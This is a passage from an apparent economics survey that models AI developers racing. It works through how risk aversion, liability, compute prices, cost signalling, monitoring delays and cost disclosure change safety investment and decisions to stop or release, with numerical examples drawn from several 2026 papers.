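With *e* = 0.5 and square-root utility, *e*′ is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. Losing safely is the middle outcome, and a concave utility function moves it closer to the best outcome and further from the worst, so the developer cares less about winning and more about avoiding disaster.

Safety in the no-information formula is inversely proportional to enmity (*e*), so when enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.293, safety rises by a factor of 1.71, up to a maximum of 1. If luck plays no part and *μ* is 0.5, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 15%. The effect is much smaller when each developer knows its own capability, because the formula then divides by 1 + *e* instead of *e*. A developer with a capability of 0.4 raises its safety by 16%, from 0.27 to 0.31.

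With exponential utility, the size of the effect depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose a safe win is worth *V* more than a disaster and *e* is 0.5. Then *e*′ = 1/(1 + exp(*RV*/2)). At the $250 billion risk tolerance used earlier for Anthropic, if *V* is $100 billion, *e*′ is 0.45 and uncapped safety rises by only 11%, while if *V* is $1 trillion, *e*′ is 0.12 and uncapped safety more than quadruples.

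Risk aversion does not always raise safety in this model. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as disaster, so there is no middle outcome and risk aversion has no effect. If losing is worse than disaster, risk aversion lowers safety, because the developer fears losing most. This could happen if a rival's victory would bankrupt the developer, while an accident would lead governments to halt the whole industry but leave the developer in business. Suppose losing is worth −0.5, so *e* is 1.5, and the developer has exponential utility with *R* = 1 on this scale. Then *e*′ is 2.03 and safety in the no-information formula falls by 26%. Emery-Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that *e* is at most 1.

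A developer that expects to suffer more from a disaster also behaves as if it had lower enmity. If disaster is worth −*d* instead of 0, rescaling the payoffs turns *e* into *e*/(1 + *d*). With *e* = 0.5, a developer that maximises its expected payoff and has *d* = 0.71 chooses the same safety as one with square-root utility and *d* = 0. If the payoffs are already utilities, as in many AI race models, *e* already includes any risk aversion, and applying a concave function would count that risk aversion twice.

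### When only one developer is cautious

The formulas assume that both developers have the same attitude to risk. A new calculation, with *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, covers two equally capable developers whose attitudes to risk differ.

| Who has square-root utility | 1's safety | 2's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Only 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.68 | 32% |

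When only developer 1 is risk-averse, developer 2 becomes safer too, even though its own attitude to risk hasn't changed. Losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a reckless one, so developer 2 has less reason to skimp on safety. In the quantity game, by contrast, the less cautious developer partly offset its rival's restraint. Developer 1's caution still lowers its chance of winning to 43%.

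The same mechanism can make a careful developer less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider states that differ in how bad a disaster would be for them, and suggest that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy racing against an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, because the autocracy takes less care.

The results so far assume that only the winner's safety matters. In a real race, both sides may run dangerous tests before either wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight *w*, and the loser's, with weight 1 − *w*. In the no-information case, this multiplies each player's safety by *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*). With equal weights and an *e* of 0.5, this lowers safety by 25%. Each player now depends partly on the other's precautions, so it has less reason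 to spend on its own. Risk aversion also matters more, because a player with lower enmity cares more about whether its rival's win is safe. Square-root utility now multiplies uncapped safety by 1.94 instead of 1.71.

### Safety that costs money

In these formulas, the only downside of safety for a developer is a lower chance of winning. In practice, the developer also has to spend money on staff, computing power and testing, and it can't recover that money if a disaster happens anyway.

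In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called spending that makes a loss less likely *self-protection* and spending that makes a loss smaller *self-insurance*. In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that a more risk-averse person always spends more on self-insurance but may spend less on self-protection.

Suppose a developer has 100 and would lose 80 in a disaster. It can spend 8 to lower the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points. A developer that maximises expected profit is indifferent to doing so, because the spending reduces its expected loss by the same amount, 8. Whether a developer with square-root utility spends the 8 depends on how likely disaster was to begin with.

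| Probability of disaster | Expected utility without the measure | Expected utility with it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from 0.1 to 0 | 9.45 | 9.59 | 10.75 |
| Cut from 0.9 to 0.8 | 5.02 | 4.69 | 5.20 |

When the measure removes the danger entirely, the developer gets a certain payoff instead of a gamble and is willing to pay extra for it. When disaster remains likely, the developer will probably bear both the loss from disaster and the cost of the measure, and end up with 12 instead of 20. Losing 8 reduces its utility more when its payoff is already this low. In this example, it buys the measure only if the initial probability of disaster is below about 34%. With exponential utility and *R* = 0.01, the limit is about 48%.

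A risk-averse developer would therefore probably pay a lot to remove a small danger from a system that is already fairly safe, but it might pay little for a modest improvement to a system that it expects to fail. If developers come to believe that disaster is likely whatever they do, risk aversion gives them a reason to save their money rather than spend it on safety.

Self-insurance doesn't have this problem, because it reduces the loss when a disaster happens. Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.9 and the developer can spend 8 to limit what a faulty system can reach, which reduces the loss from 80 to 71.1. This also saves 8 on average, but this time the risk-averse developer buys the measure, because doing so raises the developer's expected utility from 5.02 to 5.07. Risk aversion therefore favours containment and shutdown measures more consistently than it favours measures that prevent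 failures.

### Harm that the developer does not pay for

Risk aversion magnifies only the losses a developer bears itself, so its effect on safety depends on how much of the harm falls on the developer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this problem with firms that deploy AI agents and can pay to verify their work. Each firm maximises expected profit, and it spends more on verification when it bears more of the unverified risk through insurance, legal liability, disclosure rules or damage to its reputation. If firms bear too little of that risk, they deploy large numbers of unmonitored agents and leave the rare catastrophic losses to everyone else.

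Risk aversion can't make up for a lack of liability. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the public 160, and a developer with wealth of 100 must pay a share of the damage.

| Share the developer pays | Its loss | Expected-profit firm would pay to remove the risk | Firm with square-root utility would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| 50% | 80 | 8.00 | 10.75 |

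Removing the risk saves the public 16 on average. Risk aversion adds 4% to what the developer would spend on prevention when it pays a tenth of the damage, because the loss is small compared with its wealth, and 34% when it pays half. A risk-averse firm's spending on prevention therefore rises more than in proportion to the share of the damage it pays, at least until the damage exceeds what the firm is worth and limited liability protects its owners from the rest.

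### Small accidents in an ordinary market

Developers already pay for some kinds of harm. Tsoy studies a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. All the companies maximise profit. If the model gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency using it loses money or reputation.

The provider and the firms can each reduce these accidents by collecting data for safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is

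*a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how costly accidents are, *n* is the effective amount of safety data, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. If the provider collects none beyond the model's baseline, a firm collects data until *n* equals

(*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)),

where *λ* is the price of data and *A* is the amount of profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. With *β* = 1, doubling the cost of accidents, for example through higher fines, increases the amount of safety data by 41%. Halving the price of data has the same effect.

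In this model, competition makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers move between firms. Suppose *β* is 1 and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two firms each aim for 15% more safety data than is best for them jointly, and that five firms each aim for 53% more than is best for the five jointly. But each of the five aims for 17% less data than each firm does when there are only two, because more competition leaves each firm with a smaller business to protect.

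The model provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but the provider has to bargain with each firm over fees and captures only part of the gain. It may therefore invest too little, even though the firms would collectively be willing to pay it for more. If it invests more, firms that were collecting their own data cut back by the same effective amount, so total safety doesn't change until the provider has replaced all their efforts. A legal minimum for safety raises investment if it is above what the companies would choose anyway, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

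Adding risk aversion to Tsoy's model would probably change little, because the model covers frequent small losses, whose total is predictable. Tsoy deliberately leaves out rare and very large losses, for which risk aversion matters. Suppose a developer expects 100 independent accidents a year, each causing a loss of 0.1, or 10 in total. With *R* = 0.01, it would give up 10.005 to avoid them all. If it instead faced a 10% chance of one accident causing a loss of 100, the expected loss would still be 10, but it would give up 15.9 to avoid the risk.

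### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is mainly about catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. Firms care about their expected payoff.

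If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

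A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI brings the winner 100, and there is a 20% chance of doom, in which case every developer loses 150. The risk of doom stays fixed here, although in the paper it rises with the number of firms. A lone developer expects 80 − 30 = 50. With two developers, each expects 40 − 30 = 10, and with four, each expects 20 − 30 = −10. A developer that drops out while the other three continue still faces the 20% chance of losing 150, so it expects −30 and is better off staying in.

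Risk aversion doesn't remove this trap. If taking part costs nothing, staying in the race leaves a developer at least as well off in every outcome as dropping out, so even an extremely cautious developer stays. Risk aversion also makes AGI look worse to every developer. With *R* = 0.01, even a lone developer would value its gamble at −17 and choose not to build AGI, but four such developers would still race for it.

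Risk aversion does matter if taking part is expensive. In a race of four, a developer that maximizes expected profit would pay up to 20 to stay in, while a risk-averse one with *R* = 0.01 would pay at most 7.7. Developers must pay the entry cost even if doom follows, which is when a risk-averse developer minds it most. High costs could therefore drive risk-averse developers out of the race and leave it to those that don't mind risk.

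Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, likely because firms that still expect to gain from AGI have something to protect. Limits on computing power could therefore make a market with few developers less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. This resembles the earlier calculation in which one developer's risk aversion made the other safer.

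A bigger safety budget may not achieve much if research continues at the same pace. In Gan's illustrative model, laboratories racing at full speed spend 5% of their computing power on safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to spend 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%. The model assumes diminishing returns to safety spending, so five times the spending makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A rule limiting research at all the laboratories lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a scenario and is not an estimate of the real risk.

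### How the price of compute affects safety

The budgets in these models are fixed or set by rule. Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Each developer maximises its expected payoff minus what it spends, and all costs are public. If *X*ₚ is the compute used for performance and *X*ₛ the compute used for safety, then

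*p* = *BX*ₚᵝ and *s* = *AX*ₛᵅ/*p*^*θ*.

In this model, *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* set the returns to more compute. *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the odds *s* are multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both equal to one half, the odds rise by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and fall by 16% if *θ* is 1.5. Developers buy less of both kinds of compute when it becomes more expensive. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price therefore makes identical developers safer only if performance outpaces safety as developers scale up, which happens when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

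Their model also shows when a subsidy for one developer helps. A very large subsidy always makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small one can make the race less safe by adding performance without ending the competition. If *θ* is fairly high, it is better to subsidise the more productive of two developers, since narrowing the gap between them would intensify the race. It can even be better to subsidise the developer that is less worried about disaster, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values and did not prove them in general.

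### Combining safety, private costs and risk aversion

Risk aversion can be added to the model by Jensen and colleagues in the same way as to a research contest. Suppose for now that a disaster costs a developer the prize but nothing more. Let *W* be its chance of winning without any disaster, *V* the prize and *r* the price of compute. An expected-profit developer buys each kind of compute until the extra *W* from one more unit, multiplied by *V*, equals *r*. With exponential utility, it buys until the same quantity equals

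*r* × *RV*(1 − *κW*)/*κ*, where *κ* = 1 − exp(−*RV*).

A risk-averse developer therefore behaves exactly like an expected-profit developer that pays a different price for compute. With *V* = 100, *R* = 0.02 and *W* = 0.39, it acts as if compute cost 53% more. The multiplier is above 1 whenever *W* is one half or less. With the same *V* and *R*, a strong favourite whose *W* exceeds about 0.66 would act as if compute were cheaper.

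The effect of risk aversion on safety should then depend on *θ*, just as the effect of a higher price does. New calculations confirm this for two developers with a prize of 100, *α* = *β* = 1/2, *A* = 10 and *B* = 1. The table gives the chance that neither developer causes a disaster when both pay the same known price.

| *θ* | Expected profit, price 10 | Expected profit, price 20 | *R* = 0.02, price 10 |
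|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| 1.5 | 76.8% | 78.5% | 77.9% |

When *θ* is 1.5, the risk-averse developers are safer even though they use 37% less compute for safety. They also use 32% less for performance, and their weaker systems are easier to make safe. A regulator that judged developers by how much compute they use for safety would wrongly conclude that they had become more reckless.

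This pattern also holds when costs are private. Suppose each developer's price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and only that developer knows which. The next table shows the chance that a developer's own system causes a disaster.

| *θ* | Developer's price | Expected profit | *R* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 17.3% | 18.8% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 11.7% | 11.1% |

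Risk aversion has a slightly larger effect on the developer with expensive compute, which is less likely to win. When *θ* is 1.5, for example, that developer acts as if its price were 59% higher and cuts its safety compute by 40%. The figures for the developer with cheap compute are 46% and 33%. But the risk of disaster never changes by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The results change if a disaster caused by either developer costs each of them an amount *d* of its own money as well as the prize. A risk-averse developer still acts as if compute were more expensive, but it also acts as if *d* were larger. With *R* = 0.02 and a prize of 100, it treats a *d* of 50 the way a developer that maximizes expected profit would treat a *d* of 199. The last table shows the chance of no disaster when *θ* is 0.5 and both developers are known to pay 10 for compute.

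| Further loss from a disaster | Expected profit | *R* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| 50 | 77.5% | 81.8% |

Risk aversion makes this race more dangerous if developers suffer no further loss from a disaster. It makes almost no difference if the further loss is 10, and it makes the race clearly safer if the loss is 50. Most of that gain comes from developers holding back on performance, since risk-averse developers use 67% less compute for performance and only 6% less for safety. To predict whether risk aversion will make a race safer, a modeller therefore needs to know how much developers would lose in a disaster and whether safety gets harder as systems improve.

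## Deciding when a developer would stop or slow down

A developer that decides each month whether to stay in a race shows its rivals something about its costs whenever it continues. It may therefore spend more than it otherwise would, hoping that a rival will give up or cut back. Risk aversion can make a developer stop earlier if racing is riskier than stopping, or later if stopping is riskier.

### What rivals learn from continued spending

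Suppose developer B thinks that A's research costs are equally likely to be low or high. If they are low, A will certainly still be racing after six months. If they are high, there is an even chance that A will have dropped out. If B sees A still spending after six months, B should raise its estimate of the chance that A has low costs from 50% to 67%. If A lasts another six months under the same odds, the estimate rises to 80%. An early release is also evidence of low costs. If a low-cost developer has an 80% chance of releasing a system by spring and a high-cost one has a 30% chance, a spring release raises B's estimate from 50% to 73%.

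A high-cost developer may want to look like a low-cost one because rivals hold back against a strong competitor. Suppose the two developers in the earlier quantity example compete for two periods. In the first, each again sells 25 units if its cost is 30 and 15 if its cost is 50, so both know each other's costs when the second period begins.

If A has a cost of 50 but sells 25 units in the first period, it gives up 100 of profit on average. B then mistakes A for a low-cost developer and sells 6.7 fewer units in the second period, which raises A's average profit by 100. The bluff breaks even if the periods are equally long and is profitable if the second is longer.

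B should expect its rival to sell more in the first period to make its cost look low. If the second period counts twice as much as the first, a developer with a cost of 30 has to sell 28.5 units in the first period to prove that its cost is low, which is enough that a high-cost developer would lose by imitating it. This raises average first-period output from 20 to 21.4 units, so developers compete harder early on even though none is misled about its rival's cost.

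Risk aversion discourages the bluff. With two equal periods, a high-cost A that doesn't bluff earns 250 in total if B's cost is low and 578 if B's cost is high. If A bluffs, it earns 178 or 650 respectively. A's average is 414 whether or not it bluffs, but bluffing is riskier, so a risk-averse A would not bluff.

Sweeting, Tao and Wang, in *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*, study firms' incentive to make their costs look low in repeated quantity competition. When firms set prices, each instead wants its costs to look high, so that its rivals expect it to charge a lot and raise their own prices. Sweeting, Tao and Yao, in *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, find that this can push prices well above what firms would charge if they knew each other's costs, even when costs can vary only slightly. An AI developer might therefore want its rivals to overestimate its costs when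 it sets prices and to underestimate them when it builds capacity.

Signals are harder to read when demand is unpredictable, because a low price may mean either that a rival has low costs or that customers are buying less. Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2017), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, model firms that see only this noisy price. In their model, the firms eventually produce what they would if all costs were known, although each firm learns only the average of its competitors' costs. A developer with several rivals might therefore never find out which of them has cheap compute.

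In Tao and Xu's repeated price game, a firm has nothing to gain from misleading its rivals, because costs become public after each period and each firm considers only the current period.

### A rival that may never stop

Three models from 2026 directly address when AI firms stop, slow down or release a system. None includes private costs, and in all three the firms maximise expected profit.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology at a fixed speed until they stop, after which they cannot restart. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate of such a disaster is called the *hazard*. A firm that has stopped keeps selling what it has, but earns less as its rival advances. Each firm may be unsure whether its rival has stopped or would ever stop.

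If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. Suppose a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. Both firms stop after about four years, when the hazard reaches 50% and cancels out the gain from going further. Either firm can safely stop then because its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue.

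This arrangement can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, since the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is high enough that a disaster would occur after one year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival races on is worth 0.74 times. Because joint stopping is so valuable here, racing forever is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

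Doubt about the rival is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. Two rational firms can then both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope the other follows once it notices. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example and shows how confident each firm must be that its rival is rational.

| Average time to notice a stop | Belief needed to stop together | Belief needed to stop first |
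|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

With a two-year delay, the equilibria depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational. Below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17.4%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would stop first even if it expected its rival to keep racing until it noticed the stop. Two rational firms might still race forever by bad luck, but the chance of this falls quickly as firms become more confident that their rivals are rational. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the threshold, the chance that both race forever is at most 25%.

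Faster monitoring gives a firm more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also gives a firm more reason to break an agreement to stop together by racing on until it confirms that the other has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. If confirming a stop takes three years, the two can stop together. If it takes one year, a race to disaster is certain, and if it takes six months, stopping is possible again.

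The thresholds are low in this example only because a disaster is so close and stopping together is worth so much more than racing. The two opposite effects of monitoring apply more generally. Rivals might mistake a developer with very cheap compute for one that never stops, but the two kinds of firm in this model have the same costs and differ in whether they respond to incentives.

### Keeping pace with safety research

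*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the other 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms speed up, slow down, pause and restart at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety research. Development has no direct cost in this model, so firms have no costs to hide, and in the main version each firm can observe all of the other's actions.

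Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it at 30%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same however far ahead of it the firms are. If both race, their profits grow at 20% a year, compared with 10% if both pace. The paper's result then gives two cutoffs:

- **Hazard below 10% a year:** the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, so two firms that start level cannot sustain pacing.
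- **Hazard between 10% and 25%:** pacing and racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Hazard above 25%:** always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that slowed down alone would give up half of its own 50% growth, and for a firm in the lead the greater safety is now worth more than that.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as the other does, but if either starts racing, both race forever. A greater hazard, faster safety research and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

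In the version where rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a fixed delay, those capabilities also start to earn money and create danger only after that delay. A firm that breaks away builds a lead during the delay, and its rival never closes the gap. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a two-year delay lets the firm build a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress before its rival sees it.

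The longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing depends strongly on the hazard. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 30% a year, the paper's formula gives about 8 months if the hazard is 12%, 22 months if it is 15% and 4.6 years if it is 20%. At 25% or more, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay in this version, so firms may still race even when information arrives promptly.

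In this model, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it could prevent firms from stopping together. This is probably because a firm in this model can speed up again if its rival cheats, and is certain that its rival is rational, so it has less to gain from waiting for proof before it slows down. A modeller who wants to know whether faster monitoring will help should first ask how easily a developer could restart after a pause.

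### Releasing a system too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system now or wait one period. A safe system earns a profit in every period. An unsafe system causes harm, and the firm pays for part of it and withdraws the system. A firm that waits can test its own system and watch what happens to its rival's. The two systems may share faults because developers use similar methods. If one firm releases a safe system first and the other joins later, the first keeps more than half of the market. The firms do not see each other's test results, but they know each other's possible profits and liabilities.

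The first danger is that both firms release too early. Suppose a firm with the market to itself earns 100 per period from a safe system and pays 100 if the system is unsafe. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two systems' safety is 0.5, and tests find every fault. If only one firm releases now without testing, it loses 10 on average in the first period. If both do, they share the market and each loses 5 on average. The firms would earn the most in total by waiting, but each may want the advantage of being first.

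| Share the first firm keeps | Later gain from being first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | Both wait |
| 70% | 7 | Both wait, or both release |
| 90% | 13 | Both release |

In the middle case, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out. Firms with similar technology are more likely to release early because their systems' faults are correlated. A firm with a safe system is therefore more likely to face a rival that also has one, so being first matters more. If the two systems' faults were independent, the gain in the last row would be 8 instead of 13, and both firms might wait.

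The opposite problem is that each firm waits for the other to take the risk. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 62% chance of being unsafe. Tests find 70% of unsafe systems, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases alone loses 1.2 on average over the two periods, while its rival, which enters only if the first system turns out to be safe, gains 15.2. If both wait, each gains 3.2. Neither firm therefore wants to release first, even though a single early release would raise their combined profit from 6.4 to 14.

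This delay is too long only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to the public is large, society usually does best if neither firm releases early.

### Whether risk aversion favours stopping

A small example shows how risk aversion can affect the decision to stop. Developer A gets 60 if both it and developer B stop, 10 if it stops but B races, and 35 if it races, whatever B does. If A cares only about average profit, it stops when it thinks B is at least 50% likely to stop. With square-root utility, A gets 5.92 from racing and either 7.75 or 3.16 from stopping, so it stops only if it thinks B is at least 60% likely to stop. Risk aversion favours racing here because racing has a certain payoff and stopping does not. The effect almost disappears if A has 1,000 in reserve, which lowers the required probability to 50.3%.

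The payoffs can also be reversed so that stopping is the safe choice. Suppose A has an established product that earns 35 if A stops, whatever B does. Racing earns A 60 if B stops and 10 if B keeps racing. A firm that cares only about average profit races if B has at least a 50% chance of stopping, but one with square-root utility needs at least 60%. If the chance is 55%, the risk-averse firm stops and the other races.

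A modeller therefore needs to work out which action exposes the developer to more profit risk, by listing the developer's profit from each action for every possible response by the rival, with and without a disaster, and comparing the certainty equivalents. New calculations show that the answer differs between the three models.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing gives a firm a guaranteed profit, while the profit from racing depends on avoiding disaster, so risk aversion favours slowing down. In the example above, pacing and joint racing have the same average value when the hazard is 10%. If firms have square-root utility over their total discounted profit and choose once, at the start, pacing becomes better at a hazard of about 8%.

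Risk aversion has the opposite effect in *Racing to Ruin* when trust is low, making a firm less willing to stop first. Stopping first is very profitable if the rival is rational and notices in time, but most of the time the rival keeps racing. Racing is also risky in this model, because it leads to disaster, but it doesn't depend on such an unlikely success. With a six-month delay, a firm that cares about average profit would stop first if it saw a 7.9% chance that its rival was rational. A firm with square-root utility over total discounted profit would need about 10.9%.

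Risk aversion can prevent early release in the model by Choi and colleagues. When the first firm keeps 90% of the market, a firm whose rival releases early earns 23.7 on average by doing the same and 15.6 by waiting. With exponential utility and *R* = 0.01, it values early release at −5.3 and waiting at 11.6, so it waits. This result assumes the firm pays its full liability. If bankruptcy let its owners avoid part of it, early release would be less risky for them.

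*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two risk-neutral players, A and B, racing to deploy AGI, where a disaster would hurt both equally. If A waits, B deploys and A faces the same danger. A therefore expects the same harm from a disaster whether it goes first or second, so the size of that harm does not affect its decision. This result changes if the players are risk-averse.

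Suppose deployment costs 20 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. A risk-neutral player goes first if the prize is above 25, however bad the disaster would be. With exponential utility and *R* = 0.01, the prize must exceed 26 if the disaster would cost each player nothing, 36 if it would cost 100, and 73 if it would cost 200. The threshold rises because, as with the entry cost in the earlier AGI race, paying the 20 lowers a risk-averse player's utility most when disaster follows. Tan's result also assumes that B will deploy if A doesn't. If A's restraint might lead B to hold back, the size of the disaster would matter to risk-neutral players as well.

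Suppose that in the first stopping example each developer knows only its own costs. Stopping still yields 60 if the other developer stops and 10 if it races, but racing now yields 45 to a low-cost developer and 25 to a high-cost one. A expects B to stop only if B's costs are high. If A has high costs and cares only about average profit, it stops when it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that B's costs are also high. If A is risk-averse, with square-root utility, that chance must be at least about 40%.

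If A initially thinks B's costs are equally likely to be low or high, A would stop whether or not it is risk-averse. But suppose B keeps spending for six months, and A lowers its estimate of the chance that B has high costs to 33%, as in the example at the start of this section. A would still stop if it cared only about average profit, but it would keep racing if it were risk-averse. A high-cost B would then earn 25 from racing, when it could have earned 60 if both had stopped, so a high-cost developer loses by looking like a low-cost one in this game, unlike in the quantity game.

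## Judging whether disclosure slows the race

Rivals may misjudge a developer's costs if they go only by how long it keeps spending. An auditor or regulator could correct this mistake by publishing the facts, but whether this slows the race depends on which facts become public. When costs become public, risk-averse developers sell more but do slightly less research. When capabilities become public, developers become more careful if the gap between them turns out to be large and more reckless if it is small. A public commitment to safety has the largest effect in the calculations below, provided that rivals can check it and the developer can't go back on it.

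### Sharing costs in the quantity game

Suppose each developer in the quantity game learns the other's cost before choosing its output. Developer 1 can then work out exactly how much developer 2 will sell. Its profit is no longer uncertain, so a risk-averse developer has the same best response as one that cares only about average profit:

*x*₁ = (*a* − *k*₁ − *x*₂)/2.

Developer 2's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives the shared-cost equilibrium in Sakai's model:

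*x*₁ = (*a* − 2*k*₁ + *k*₂)/3.

When developers disclose their costs, their average output is (*a* − *m*)/3, or 20 in the earlier example with *a* = 100 and *m* = 40. Developers that maximize expected profit average the same output without disclosure. A risk-averse pair with *R* = 0.03125 raises its average from 17.14 to 20, because disclosure removes the uncertainty that made it produce less. Disclosure therefore speeds up this part of the competition when developers are risk-averse.

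The increase is smaller if developers also face other risks. If *R* is 0.005 and demand is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10, disclosing costs raises average output only from 16.8 to 17.1.

Sharing costs also makes each developer's output more variable. The variance of output becomes (5 − 4*r*)*v*/9, which is 55.6 when the costs are independent and have a variance of 100. The table applies Sakai's formulas to the same example, giving each figure first with secret costs and then with shared costs. The certainty equivalent here is for the whole game, before a developer learns even its own cost. Consumer surplus is the value that buyers get beyond what they pay.

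| | *R* = 0 | *R* = 0.005 | *R* = 0.03125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output of each developer | 20 → 20 | 19.3 → 20 | 17.1 → 20 |
| Variance of that output | 25 → 55.6 | 22.4 → 55.6 | 16 → 55.6 |
| Average profit | 425 → 456 | 438 → 456 | 465 → 456 |
| Certainty equivalent | 425 → 456 | 339 → 301 | 176 → 113 |
| Consumer surplus | 825 → 811 | 766 → 811 | 604 → 811 |

Disclosing costs helps developers that care only about average profit and hurts both risk-averse pairs, because it raises average profit but also makes profit riskier. For example, when each cost is either 30 or 50, disclosure raises the best possible profit for expected-profit developers from 750 to 900, because a low-cost developer can expand when it knows its rival's cost is high. It also lowers the worst possible profit from 150 to 100, because a high-cost developer now faces a rival that knows its cost is high.

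Sakai expects firms to gain from the rise in average output, which he calls the mean effect, and to lose from the rise in its variance, which he calls the variance effect. In the last column of the table, though, even average profit falls, because the developers' caution had been keeping the price up.

In this example, developers gain from sharing their costs only if *R* is below about 0.0015. Bickel's lower estimates of corporate risk tolerance imply an *R* between 0.0012 and 0.0059 for a developer worth ten times its annual profit, which is mostly above that limit. If the developer were worth thirty times its annual profit, the range would fall to about 0.0004 to 0.002, mostly below the limit. AI companies with high valuations relative to profit might therefore agree to share their costs even if they are as cautious, relative to their value, as the firms Bickel studied.

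Sakai also finds that sharing is more likely to help when the market is small, meaning that *a* − *m* is low. This condition is of limited use because, with *R* = 0.03125 and a standard deviation of 10, sharing would help only if *a* − *m* were below about 23, and the formula would then give a developer a negative output 15% of the time. He adds that sharing is less attractive when costs are positively correlated, as they probably are in AI, but a correlation of 0.5 lowers the limit on *R* here only from about 0.0015 to 0.0014.

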